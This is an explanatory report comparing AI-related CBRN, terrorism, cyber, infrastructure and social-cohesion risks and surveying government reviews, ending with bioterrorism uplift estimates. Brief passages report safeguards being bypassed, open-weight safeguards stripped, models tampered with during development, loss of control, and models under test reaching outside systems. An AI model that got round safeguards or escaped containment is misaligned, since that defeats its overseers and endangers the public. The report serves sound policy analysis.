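# Weapons proliferation and terrorism risks from AI, compared with cyber, infrastructure and social risks

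## The kinds of national security risk and what AI could change

Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to national security when it helps someone attack a country's people, essential services or political life, or gives attackers a new target. Government reviews repeatedly identify five kinds of risk: the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, terrorism, cyberattack, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to social cohesion. All five are older than AI. After a series of expert meetings, the Federation of American Scientists concluded in *Converging Risks* (2026) that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they affect one another, rather than only adding a new category.

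The categories are easier to distinguish using a hypothetical case in which a terrorist group breaks into the computers that run an electricity network and cuts the power to a city.

### What makes a risk a matter of national security

Governments have found national security hard to define. British governments have traditionally left the term undefined, according to the DSMA Committee's *What is ‘National Security’?*. The committee, which advises the British media on publishing security information, loosely defines it as the security and well-being of the country, its overseas territories and its citizens, together with its system of government. New Zealand's parliament changed an intelligence bill that contained a definition because, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), officials thought the wording needlessly complex and its scope unclear.

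In *Terrorism and National Security* (2025), Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threats Legislation, offered a principle instead of a definition. He compared two British knife attacks of 2024. In April a neo-Nazi, Callum Parslow, stabbed a recent migrant at a hotel in Worcestershire. The victim survived, and few people heard about the attack. In July Axel Rudakubana committed the mass stabbing in Southport, which frightened the country far more, but only Parslow's attack was terrorism. Hall argues that a person who uses violence for a cause is trying to take control away from voters. If he is not stopped, the community ends up accommodating his views because he is violent, whether or not he is right. Fear of ordinary murder can change policy too, but then the public and its government choose the new policy freely.

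Hall admits that this works badly for lone attackers, since no single stabbing will bring about forced repatriation. He answers that the effects of attackers who share an ideology add up, and a democracy may start to bend to them as a group. That seems reasonable, though deciding who belongs to the group takes a good deal of judgement.

On this view, motive matters as well as damage. A criminal gang that blacked out the city for a ransom would leave the hospitals just as dark, but it would want money rather than a say in government. Hall adds a more practical test of whether the security services are the right people to respond. Poverty is harmful, for example, but nobody expects MI5, the UK's domestic security service, to relieve it. The security services' responsibilities can also change. According to MI5's *What We Do*, the service began helping police with serious crime in 1996 and suspended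 the work in 2006.

A crime can become a national security matter because of its seriousness alone. In early September 2026 German authorities were investigating disruption at two power substations as possible sabotage, and one of them for possible links to terrorism, according to AP's *Germany probes suspected sabotage after disruption at 2 power substations* (2026). Police arrested a man who had claimed responsibility for attacks on the grid. The federal prosecutor took over on 10 September because the cases were so serious, according to Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026). The offence under investigation became "constitutional sabotage", with no allegation that the attacks were directed from abroad, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026).

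Product safety usually involves no adversary. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, it has malfunctioned, and its maker, a regulator or a court is responsible for the remedy. But malfunctions can do national damage. In November 2026 the United States went through more than a week of outages that halted flights for hours and interrupted bank transactions. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials saw no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, and that they traced the flight stoppage to an upgrade of old equipment. Emergency planners therefore use a broader category than national security. The Cabinet Office, which produces the UK's National Risk Register, includes accidents and natural hazards as well as attacks if they would have a substantial effect on safety, security or critical systems at a national level.

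### The five categories

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are grouped together because each can cause harm that ordinary arms cannot. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins produced by living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons rely on one. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the materials and knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lacked them, which is dangerous even before anyone attacks.

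Terrorism has a legal definition in many countries. The definition in the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000*, as first enacted, has three parts. The first is an action or a threat of one, from a list that includes serious violence, serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system. The second is an aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, though this part does not apply where firearms or explosives are involved. The third is the purpose of advancing a political, religious or ideological cause. The blackout meets all three parts, even though it involves no firearms or explosives. The ransom gang does not meet the third. Most terrorism is far simpler. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists vehicles, knives, explosives and fire as typical means. These are all used in conventional attacks, which are attacks without CBRN weapons.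 The people responsible are usually non-state actors, meaning organisations or individuals acting outside any government.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned, defines a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device, for instance to steal or destroy information. The definition covers everything from a stolen password to a blackout, regardless of who attacks or why.

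Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and communications. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, uses the official British test, under which an element is critical if its loss would badly damage essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. In December 2025 attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy system through a cyberattack on distributed energy resources, the small generating sites spread across the grid. Attacks of this kind can physically harm people as well as disrupt computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario from the 2026 National Risk Register in which malware leaves a water company unable to monitor its own equipment, with some deaths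 and months of recovery.

Social cohesion is the trust and common ground that let a society settle disputes without violence. Propaganda, radicalisation and covert influence can weaken it. The UK government warns that hostile states spread disinformation to erode public trust and divide communities, and its 2026 register has a new entry on interference in democracy. Such harm is slow and hard to date. Hall argues that disinformation and low-level sabotage, though well short of terrorism, could eventually do more damage to national security, for example by changing how voters think about rearmament.

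### Why one event can fall under several categories

These five categories describe different features of a risk, so a single event can fall into several of them. "CBRN" refers to a type of weapon, "terrorism" to a kind of actor and a purpose, "cyberattack" to a method, "critical infrastructure" to a target, and "harm to social cohesion" to an effect.

| Event | CBRN weapon | Terrorism | Cyberattack | Infrastructure damage | Harm to social cohesion |
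|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group blacks out a city by cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, if blame or panic spreads |
| The same group does it with explosives | No | Yes | No | Yes | Likely, as above |
| Criminal gang does it by cyberattack for ransom | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Failed upgrade causes the same blackout | No | No | No | Yes | Possible |
| Terrorist group releases a pathogen | Yes | Yes | No | If hospitals are overwhelmed | Likely |
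| Foreign state runs a covert disinformation campaign | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Official risk categories can be arbitrary. The nine scenarios in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) all involve the same method, a cyber attack. Officials classified four as terrorism risks (electricity, gas, fuel and civil nuclear sites), three as cyber risks (telecommunications, transport and health) and two, both financial, as state threats. The hypothetical blackout would therefore count as a terrorism risk, while the same intrusion at a bank would count as a state threat.

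The reasonable worst case for the electricity scenario, meaning the most severe version that planners still judge plausible, is a total failure of Britain's transmission network in winter. Everyone without a generator would lose power at once, which would disrupt phone, water, sewage, fuel and gas supplies. Restoring power fully could take up to seven days, and restoring some critical services could take several months, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry. Britain has never lost power nationwide. Other countries have had similar failures, but natural hazards caused them, not hackers.

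Anyone who ranks the five categories has to decide where such an event belongs. If it goes under terrorism, terrorism looks worse and cyberattack milder, although the danger is the same. If it goes under both, the same deaths count twice.

### Two meanings of proliferation

In arms control, proliferation means the spread of weapons. Writers on AI often use the same word for the spread of AI capability itself, and the two are easy to confuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* lists the proliferation of CBRN weapons among the risks that AI makes worse. It also describes AI spreading rapidly across states, firms and non-state actors, which makes access harder to control. Bengio and colleagues warn of the "uncontrolled proliferation of offensive capabilities", by which they mean hacking tools.

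The word "proliferation", used alone, is best kept for the spread of weapons, which differs from the spread of AI capability. A weapon needs materials and equipment that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop, whereas an AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Nuclear weapons also began inside governments, while private companies build most advanced AI. The spread of AI capability leads to the spread of weapons only if a group lacked knowledge or skill. If it lacked materials, a better model may not help. A group that downloads a model and uses it to help black out a city has also benefited from the spread of AI capability, though no CBRN weapon is involved.

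### What AI can change

AI can give people knowledge by explaining an unfamiliar technical field, answering follow-up questions and finding the error in a failed attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that models can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by doing. A member of the terrorist group who knows nothing about power systems could learn about them faster from a model than from a textbook.

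AI can also do the work itself, which is a different worry from the first because the attacker does not need to learn anything. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write and test software and search it for flaws. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The Federation of American Scientists says AI tools reduce the time, money and expertise needed for a sophisticated cyber operation. This allows new people to carry out attacks and existing attackers to operate on a larger scale. For example, the group might try to black out ten cities instead of one, or follow the blackout with thousands of false messages about who caused it. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had mainly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of cyberattack and had not created new ones.

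Finally, AI systems are new targets. Attackers can feed a system malicious inputs or corrupt the data it relies on. If the electricity company uses AI to watch for intruders, the group could attack that system first. Some researchers also worry that someone could secretly tamper with a model during its development so that it later misbehaves. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is feasible in practice.

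A formula from security analysis helps to sort these effects. In *Converging Risks* the Federation of American Scientists uses

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat covers the attackers' intentions and abilities, vulnerability the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence the harm that follows. Knowledge, labour, lower cost and scale mostly raise the threat. New targets raise vulnerability. AI can raise the consequence as well, by leaving defenders less time to react. Because the terms multiply, a reduction in any one of them reduces the whole: a hospital with a working generator faces less risk from the blackout even if the group is as skilled and determined as before. Nobody can measure the three terms with much precision, so the formula is a way to organise an argument and gives no reliable number.

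### Uplift, dual use, open-weight models and safeguards

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with resources already available, such as a search engine. If 20 in 100 amateurs can complete a step with the internet alone and 30 in 100 can with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points. If 30 succeed either way, there is no uplift, even if the model's answers look alarming. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Law and treaties restrict such experiments for biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

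A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk that releasing a particular model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model might give large uplift over a search engine but add very little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

A dual-use capability can serve good or bad ends. A system that helps a biologist analyse data may also make a harmful experiment easier, and one that finds software flaws helps either the owner or an intruder, depending on who finds them first. A simple ban on dangerous capabilities would therefore also block beneficial uses. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions on cyber tools could slow the spread of defences and weaken national security.

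A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now, even though it is just as capable as it was then.

An open-weight model has trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that anyone can download and then run or alter outside the developer's control. Researchers and smaller firms benefit greatly from this, but the developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it. In late 2025, an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, attackers will be able to download models as capable as today's closed frontier models within about a year.

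Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and suspend accounts. They increasingly layer these measures so that if one fails, the others can still work. The same 2025 update found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. With an open-weight model, users can remove some of the safeguards, and the others don't apply.

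The evidence on the five risks varies widely in quality. Cyberattacks leave a record of incidents, while fears about biological weapons are based largely on laboratory tests, modelling and expert judgement. Governments still have to decide which risks deserve the most money and attention, and on what evidence.

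## How government-commissioned reviews have listed the risks

Between 2021 and 2026 the United Nations, the British and American governments and a US congressional committee published lists of the ways AI could threaten security. The lists overlap a good deal, but only the British government put the risks in any order, and none of the lists included a measure for comparing a nerve agent with a blackout or a disinformation campaign.

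### Early reviews and how their forecasts fared

*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021) is a joint study by the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), funded by Saudi Arabia. Their staff worked mostly from articles, official reports and press coverage. In February 2021 they also held an online meeting of 27 people from governments, companies, universities and international bodies, who checked the draft and suggested recommendations. Of the participants, 44% thought it "very likely" that terrorists would use AI maliciously, 56% thought it "somewhat likely" and none chose "unlikely". Yet UNICRI and UNCCT had found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly.

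The division of threats into cyber, physical and political comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others. Later writers usually credit it to this study by UNICRI and UNCCT, which summarised the paper. UNICRI and UNCCT found "political" an awkward label, because most people think of all terrorism as political. They kept the cyber and physical categories and added others for financing, for propaganda and disinformation, and for other tactics such as surveillance and forged passports. Under these headings they described 16 possible uses of AI.

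The experts also scored three fictional scenarios from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). An AI-assisted cyberattack that ruins a country's vaccine supply scored 3.1, and a swarm of drones that recognises and kills an activist scored 2.8. The highest score, 3.8, went to a conventional attack in which extremists cross a border unnoticed and bomb a capital city. AI helps only with their travel documents, which are purchased passports with digitally blended photographs.

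UNICRI and UNCCT judged that terrorists had little ability to use AI, and noted that they had used firearms and explosives effectively for more than a century. They thought terrorists might find it easier to attack other people's AI systems, for example by feeding false data to a traffic app to steer crowds. They recommended, in no order of priority, more research, training for officials, guidelines for responding to AI-enabled attacks and wider cooperation.

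Some of this has held up well. Europol's 2024 report on terrorism described terrorists using AI for propaganda and recruitment, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cities* (Fricke and Townsend-Drake, 2025), a study for a network of city authorities that prepare for terrorism. But none of the 16 uses was a chatbot that answers an attacker's questions. The experts in 2021 had mainly pictured AI being used to make fakes, guess passwords and fly drones. After a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas, the local sheriff said the person responsible had used ChatGPT for help with the device, the first such case he knew of on American soil.

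The British government published its assessment in October 2023, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The assessment was one of three documents, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, went to a panel of outside reviewers and carried a notice that it was not official policy. The security assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion. It left out military uses and made no recommendations.

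UK government officials sorted the risks into three overlapping domains. They judged that digital risks, such as cyberattacks and fraud, were the most likely and would have the greatest impact up to 2025. They expected risks to political systems and societies to grow until they were as significant. Physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure and other physical systems. One of the six main risks the officials named was "weapon instruction", meaning help with physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They expected terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains to keep hindering sophisticated attacks of this kind.

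The assessment came with a scale for its words of probability. "Unlikely" meant a 25–35% chance, "highly unlikely" 10–20% and "almost certain" 95–100%. This makes it easier to check than the other early reviews:

- The government thought it highly unlikely that open-source models would overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. They did not, although the gap had shrunk to less than a year by late 2025.
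- It expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. That matches what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found about cyberattacks.
- It thought AI unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. Bengio and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still described attackers using AI tools to assist their operations.
- It called experiments in finding software flaws much less mature than other uses in hacking. Progress here soon overtook that description. By August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had reached and affected real outside systems, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*.
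- It expected supply chains to hold back sophisticated physical attacks. Fricke and Townsend-Drake found in 2025 that novel attacks using AI had been slow to appear, which fits the forecast but does not prove that supply chains were the reason.

Officials ranked digital risks first and forecast that political and societal risks would come to equal them. That forecast is the most important one for any ranking, but officials never stated how they would measure either kind of risk. As a result, nobody can check the forecast or show that the original ranking was right.

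### Gladstone AI and the catastrophic risks

The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with CBRN dangers, was deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, it commissioned a study in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, under a $250,000 contract with Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology.

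The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and contacts inside the leading AI laboratories. The plan divides the risks into two categories. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI for catastrophic harm, such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Loss of control means that a system becomes so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. The plan does not rank one above the other, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes human extinction.

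They proposed five lines of effort:

1. Interim safeguards, including export controls on the chips and other supplies that advanced AI needs.
2. Better preparation within government, with training, warning signs to watch for and contingency plans.
3. Public money for technical safety research and standards.
4. A regulatory agency with licensing powers, together with criminal and civil liability.
5. International law, an international agency to check compliance, and joint controls on the supply chain.

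Harris and colleagues measured the strictness of such rules by the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor starting from nothing would need to train a system equal to the best available. Their example was a set of rules that would keep this time at 18 months for a system equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, even under worst-case assumptions. The measure resembles arms controllers' estimates of how long a country would need to produce material for a nuclear bomb, and it suits a client whose work is nonproliferation.

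The full plan went further than most governments had contemplated. Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and the plan suggested that a new agency might set the limit just above the level used for GPT-4. The plan also called on the authorities to urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty.

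Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training limit without an outside shock. American policy at the time used computing thresholds to trigger monitoring and extra requirements, but did not forbid training above them. Allen has been right so far, as the United States has no such prohibition and companies have trained many models well beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that a ban on open weights would work, because American law has limited reach and the open-source community might move to Europe.

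The plan's authors conceded much of this. They told TIME that many people in the industry would find the plan overzealous, and wrote in it that some recommendations might be flawed and needed expert vetting. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said that the team had looked hard for an alternative to restricting it. They settled on restriction because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. This does not answer Allen's point about developers in other countries, which they hoped to address through the fifth line of effort.

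The study may also repeat its interviewees' worries back to the government, because people who work on AI safety tend to worry about it. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris replied that the team had sought out every important group with an informed opinion, including sceptics of AI risk. It had also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction challenged its analysis and recommendations. These steps make it less likely that the team overlooked an argument, but they do not establish the probability of any of the catastrophes. The team calls the timing and degree of risk "highly uncertain".

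Gladstone also has a commercial interest in its recommendations. TIME pointed out that Gladstone, which sells briefings to officials, recommended heavy spending on educating officials about AI. UNICRI and UNCCT had earlier cited a warning by the terrorism researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants may gain from an alarming account of problems they are paid to address. The Harris brothers answer critics by citing their past as founders of an AI company as evidence that they have the industry's interests at heart. That addresses the suspicion that they are hostile to the technology but not the concern about their commercial interest, though this interest doesn't prove that they are wrong.

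The plan has a more basic limitation as evidence for ranking risks. It was written to counter catastrophic risks, so it does not compare them with smaller ones. It shows what alarmed people close to the technology in 2023, but does not address whether the same money would save more lives if spent on hospital cyber security.

The Department of Homeland Security addressed some of the same risks in a 2024 report on how AI might help people develop CBRN weapons. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the report, and the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote it after consulting scientists, companies and other agencies. The office warned that wider use of AI could make existing gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security more dangerous, and called for government, industry and researchers to work together on common safeguards.

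A second document, published in April 2024, gave safety guidelines to the owners of critical infrastructure. It drew on risk assessments from the agencies responsible for each sector and grouped the risks into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI, which require no attacker. The department organized one document around a type of weapon and the other around a type of target, without saying which danger was greater. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

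### The reviews of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* also originated at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writing team had full control over the content. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and the advisers, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined version.

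Bengio and colleagues sorted the risks by how they arise. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. They did not rank these risks or recommend policies, but they described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

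The 2026 edition is also narrower than the previous one, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It leaves these subjects out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, on the expectation that other bodies would cover them. One such body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 and which issued a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's mandate includes the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks, excludes military uses, and calls for summaries that inform policy without prescribing it. Its subject is therefore much wider than national security, and its terms of reference do not include ranking attacks.

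The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) contains the broadest of the security lists, although AI was not the committee's main subject. It was published on 31 August, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks. Members of both parties spent a year on it. According to the committee, they held classified and unclassified briefings, two public hearings with expert witnesses, and a discussion with families of people who died on Flight 93, one of the hijacked aircraft. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) reported that they were looking in part for threats the original commission had not fully anticipated in 2004.

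The committee described ten threats: competition between great powers, foreign spying, irregular warfare, new technologies, foreign terrorist organisations, homegrown violent extremists, drones, cyberattacks, foreign influence, and economic warfare and espionage. It placed AI under new technologies, where it covered cyber operations, propaganda and the possible misuse of biology. It also discussed AI under cyberattacks and foreign influence. The committee did not rank the threats, but it complained that nearly two decades of focus on terrorism had drawn attention away from hostile states.

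One of the committee's 20 recommendations was to address "Black Swan" risks from AI, which are rare events with very large consequences that few people foresee. The committee thought that AI models might make it much easier for terrorists and others to carry out more destructive attacks, but it offered little on how to prevent this. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* mocked the result, quoting a passage in which the committee urges policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists and then calls on the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The criticism is fair for AI, but most of the other recommendations, on matters such as information sharing and border records, are much more specific.

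### The lists side by side

The table compares each review with the five kinds of risk used here. Terrorism covers only conventional attacks, so that it does not overlap with CBRN weapons.

| Review | CBRN weapons | Conventional terrorism | Cyberattack | Critical infrastructure | Social cohesion | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICRI and UNCCT, 2021 | Biological weapons, as one kind of physical attack | Drones and driverless vehicles | A main category | Discussed as a target | Propaganda and disinformation | None; scores for three scenarios |
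| UK government, 2023 | Chemical, biological and radiological, under "weapon instruction" | Part of "weapon instruction" | Part of the digital domain | Mainly in the physical domain | Part of the political and societal domain | Digital first |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Part of weaponization | No category | Part of weaponization | No category | No category | None |
| Homeland Security, 2024 (two documents) | Subject of one document | Physical attacks on infrastructure only | Attacks on infrastructure only | Subject of the other document | No category | None |
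| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Biological and chemical | No category | Own heading | No category | Influence and manipulation | None |
| House Intelligence Committee, 2026 | Misuse of biology, under new technologies | Two categories, and a third for drones | Own category | Discussed under cyberattacks and drones | Foreign influence | None |

Several reviews also list risks that fit none of the columns. The most prominent is loss of control, which makes up half of the study by Harris and colleagues.

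Cyberattack appears in every row, but this is limited evidence of its importance. The reviews are not independent of one another, and people tend to fill in headings that are already in use. Fricke and Townsend-Drake took the cyber, physical and political division from the UN study, which had taken it from the 2018 paper. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used nearly the same three headings in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues), a study based on contact with more than 50 experts. The British government also used nearly the same headings.

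### Why the lists differ

The reviews list different risks mostly because their sponsors had different mandates. A study for a nonproliferation bureau covered dangers like weapons of mass destruction, and one for a counter-terrorism office covered terrorists. Homeland Security wrote two documents in response to two instructions from the president. A review may therefore omit a risk only because someone else was responsible for covering it. Fricke and Townsend-Drake, for instance, left cyber threats out of their 2025 study because their network had already published a separate report on them.

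Qiao and colleagues, who wrote for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, noted that existing frameworks classify AI risks by source, consequence, setting or the type of regulation they require. They classified risks by consequence and identified five areas. They judged that three were causing the most pressure in late 2026: crime and misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. These correspond roughly to the three British domains of 2023. Another area covered catastrophic risks, which they thought were poorly understood but potentially very severe.

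The categories overlap even in this careful scheme. Qiao and colleagues put access to dangerous knowledge under crime and misuse, and the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risks. The case of a terrorist who learned from a model how to make a biological weapon would belong in both, so how often a danger appears in such lists is a poor guide to its size.

The reviews also differed in their access to secret evidence. The British officials used intelligence assessments and the House committee had classified briefings, whereas UNICRI and UNCCT relied on open sources. An intelligence service may know of failed plots that never reached the press, which is a reason to give the first two some extra weight, though outsiders cannot tell how much without seeing the evidence. Access to secret material did not always lead to greater alarm. The British government had such access and expected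 supply chains to hold terrorists back, while the most frightening account came from Gladstone's interviews and workshops.

Interviews bring out possible threats but are a poor way to weigh them. Someone who has thought of a frightening scenario will mention it, and the interviewer has little reason to leave it out. The reviews on terrorism also had a principle that encouraged including such scenarios. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission blamed the attacks partly on a failure of imagination. UNICRI and UNCCT cited that lesson when they chose to err on the side of caution, and a witness, Benjamin Buchanan, applied it to AI before the House committee in 2026. The lesson is a sound reason to list a threat, but it doesn't help rank threats, because it applies equally to anything someone can imagine.

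The technology also changed between reviews. In 2021 the UN's experts worried about fake faces and stolen passwords. In 2023 the British government wrote about chatbots that anyone could use. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An early review's low placement of these weapons may have been reasonable at the time but may now be out of date.

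### What is missing

Conventional terrorism is the largest gap in these reviews. Most terrorist attacks are conventional, yet neither Harris and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues gave AI-assisted conventional attacks their own category. The British government included them under weapon instruction. UNICRI and UNCCT covered the more futuristic methods, drones and driverless cars. The House committee wrote at length about extremists who use firearms, vehicles and knives and give little or no warning, but it discussed them separately from AI. Beyond a general warning about more destructive attacks, it did not examine whether a chatbot makes a shooting or a car attack easier to plan. Fricke and Townsend-Drake make the plainest comparison, mentioning in passing that low-tech attacks are still considered more likely.

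The CBRN category also covers less than its name suggests. Bengio and colleagues examine only biological and chemical risks, and the British list of 2023 includes radiological weapons but not nuclear ones. Most of these reviews give little attention to the risk that AI might help people build nuclear weapons. The reviews also largely omit military uses of AI by states. The British government, the UN's scientific panel, and Qiao and colleagues all exclude them.

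The reviews also lack a common scale, so one review's assessments cannot be converted into another's. The UN's experts scored the likelihood of three scenarios from 0 to 5, giving forged passports 3.8, but did not score the damage. The British government defined its terms for probability, such as the "highly unlikely" it used for open-source models, but never defined impact. Harris and colleagues described the worst outcomes, including extinction, without estimating their likelihood.

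## The view that mass-casualty weapons come first

People who rank CBRN weapons above the other dangers point first to the number of deaths one attack could cause. Most are thinking of biological weapons, especially those that could start an epidemic. They argue that the people most willing to cause mass death have so far lacked the skill to do it, and that AI could supply that skill.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" among the ways individuals and small groups could use AI for destruction. He thought the use of AI to seize power, probably by governments and other large organisations, was even more worrying. Amodei knows Anthropic's internal test results, but he also has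 a commercial interest in how governments regulate models like his.

Others hold weaker versions of this view. Harris and colleagues treated biological and chemical attacks as a central concern in their plan for the State Department, and the House Intelligence Committee warned of rare AI catastrophes, but neither ranked these dangers first.

### The gap between skill and intent

A mass killing needs someone who wants to do it and is able to. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics and other new technologies would put great destruction within reach of small groups, because these technologies would not require the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons do. Amodei builds on this, writing that a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training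 and discipline to release one.

As exceptions, Amodei cites Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious disease, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, explained the rarity of such attacks more simply in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy".

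A hypothetical calculation shows why the gap between intent and skill matters. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 100 want to cause mass death and one adult in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raises the skilled share to one in 100, the expected number rises to one, even though no more people want to kill. If skilled people are less inclined to kill than everyone else, as Amodei suspects, the starting number is lower and the increase is steeper.

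Amodei expects AI to close the gap by coaching people. He compares this to a technical support expert helping someone through a computer problem, but over weeks or months.

Amodei thinks a major biological attack could kill millions. A contagious disease spreads on its own, while governments have to detect it and then organise treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people. He ranks cyberattacks lower because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. An epidemic can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore its computers after a cyberattack and repair the flaw that let the hackers in. Governments usually learn from attacks and tighten security afterwards, but holders of this view want to act before the first major biological attack because it could kill so many people.

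They also take little comfort from the absence of such an attack so far. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They recommend that analysts write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

### An attempt to put numbers on it

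Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made such an estimate for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimated how many people could make such a virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

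He then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. It would have to enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would have to help produce attack plans that a panel of experts found satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the results were:

| Estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
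| Chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The expected deaths are an average over many possible years. Even with AI help, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, but one that occurred would kill around 2.5 million people.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this model but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that the newcomers would be less likely to try. He put the rate of attempts among biologists with laboratory doctorates at about 0.3 per million a year, five times the rate he assumed for science graduates with AI help. Amodei suggests the opposite, that skilled people have less desire to kill. The argument holds under either assumption, since a large enough group of newcomers can raise the danger even if each is less likely to act.

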